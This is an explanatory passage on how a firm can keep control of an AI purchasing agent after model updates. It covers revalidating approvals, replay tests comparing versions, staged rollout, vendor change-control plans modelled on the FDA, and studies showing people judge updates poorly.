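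Continuous authorization also covers actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. Suppose the agent gets permission to sign a contract on Monday, the firm narrows its authority after an update on Tuesday, and the contract is due to go out on Wednesday. Under the proposal, the permission carries a number that identifies the state of the agent's authority on Monday. That number is out of date by Wednesday, so the system blocks the contract and requires a new decision. Shajari tested these rules only on simulated trading. In practice, they depend on someone having listed the right connections beforehand, and a new model might affect all of them.

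The firm can also compare the old and new versions by replaying identical tasks on both, as Khan and Kumar suggest. Suppose the old version made 1,000 purchases that passed review. If the new version makes the same choice in 960 of them, those 960 choices pass as well, and a manager has to review only the other 40. This uses the old record better than guessing a value for κ, because each replayed purchase actually tests the new version.

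Some differences will be due to chance, so the firm should replay the old version too and see how often its decisions differ from its original ones. The firm must also clear the original purchases from the new version's memory, or the new version could copy them. Negotiations are harder to replay because nobody knows how the supplier would have replied to a different opening offer.

For negotiations, the firm can give the new version a share of live purchases. With a tenth of them, it makes two a day and takes 75 days to reach 150 purchases, which is more than half of the 120 days before the next update. With half, it needs only 15 days, but five times as many purchases a day depend on an untested version. The firm can limit that risk by giving the new version half of the small purchases and none of the large ones until it has passed 150.

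The US Food and Drug Administration faces the same problem with medical devices that use AI. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer tells the agency what it intends to change, how it will develop and test each change, and what risks the changes bring. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may need one.

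A firm could ask its vendor for a similar plan. The plan might let the agent keep a $1,000 cap after a model update if the new version passes an agreed replay test, but require fresh approval before the agent gains a tool for signing contracts. Agreeing on the test beforehand makes it harder for the vendor to choose one the new version happens to pass. The vendor also knows what it has to do to keep the cap, which it wouldn't if the cap simply expired. The plan cannot cover changes the vendor didn't foresee, just as AWS's release test cannot catch failures nobody thought to test.

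### How people judge an update

In many firms a manager will decide whether to trust the new version, and people are not good at telling when an update has made an agent worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. The system then offered an updated agent, with a warning that updates could help or harm. Most participants chose whether to accept each update.

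Some participants watched both agents on the board where they had given their corrections. When an update made the agent worse across all boards, these participants made the right choice only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Others watched a board the researchers had picked because the two agents' scores differed most on it, and they were right 72.7% of the time. Yet both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen.

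The task was a simple game, and the participants were not experts. Still, vendors often answer a complaint in the less informative way. When a manager objects to how the agent handled one contract, the vendor shows her the new version handling it correctly. She learns that the vendor fixed that problem, but not whether the update caused others. She would learn more from the purchases on which the two versions disagree most, which a replay would identify.

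An update that makes the agent more accurate can still leave the firm worse off, because what people have learned about when to overrule the agent may no longer apply. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), an early study of people who work with an AI system.

Suppose the old version misread 10% of contracts, all of them in foreign languages. The manager learned to check foreign contracts and caught every error. The new version misreads 5% of contracts, including 3% that are domestic contracts with unusual payment terms, which the old version read correctly. If the manager still checks only foreign contracts, the firm will sign contracts that the agent has misread, which it never did before, even though the agent now makes half as many errors.

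Bansal and colleagues propose measuring the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Here that is 87 out of 90, or about 97%. They also suggest training new versions to avoid errors the old one didn't make, even if this somewhat lowers overall accuracy. A firm that buys its software can't train it this way, but it can ask the vendor which kinds of purchase the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and have its managers check those first.
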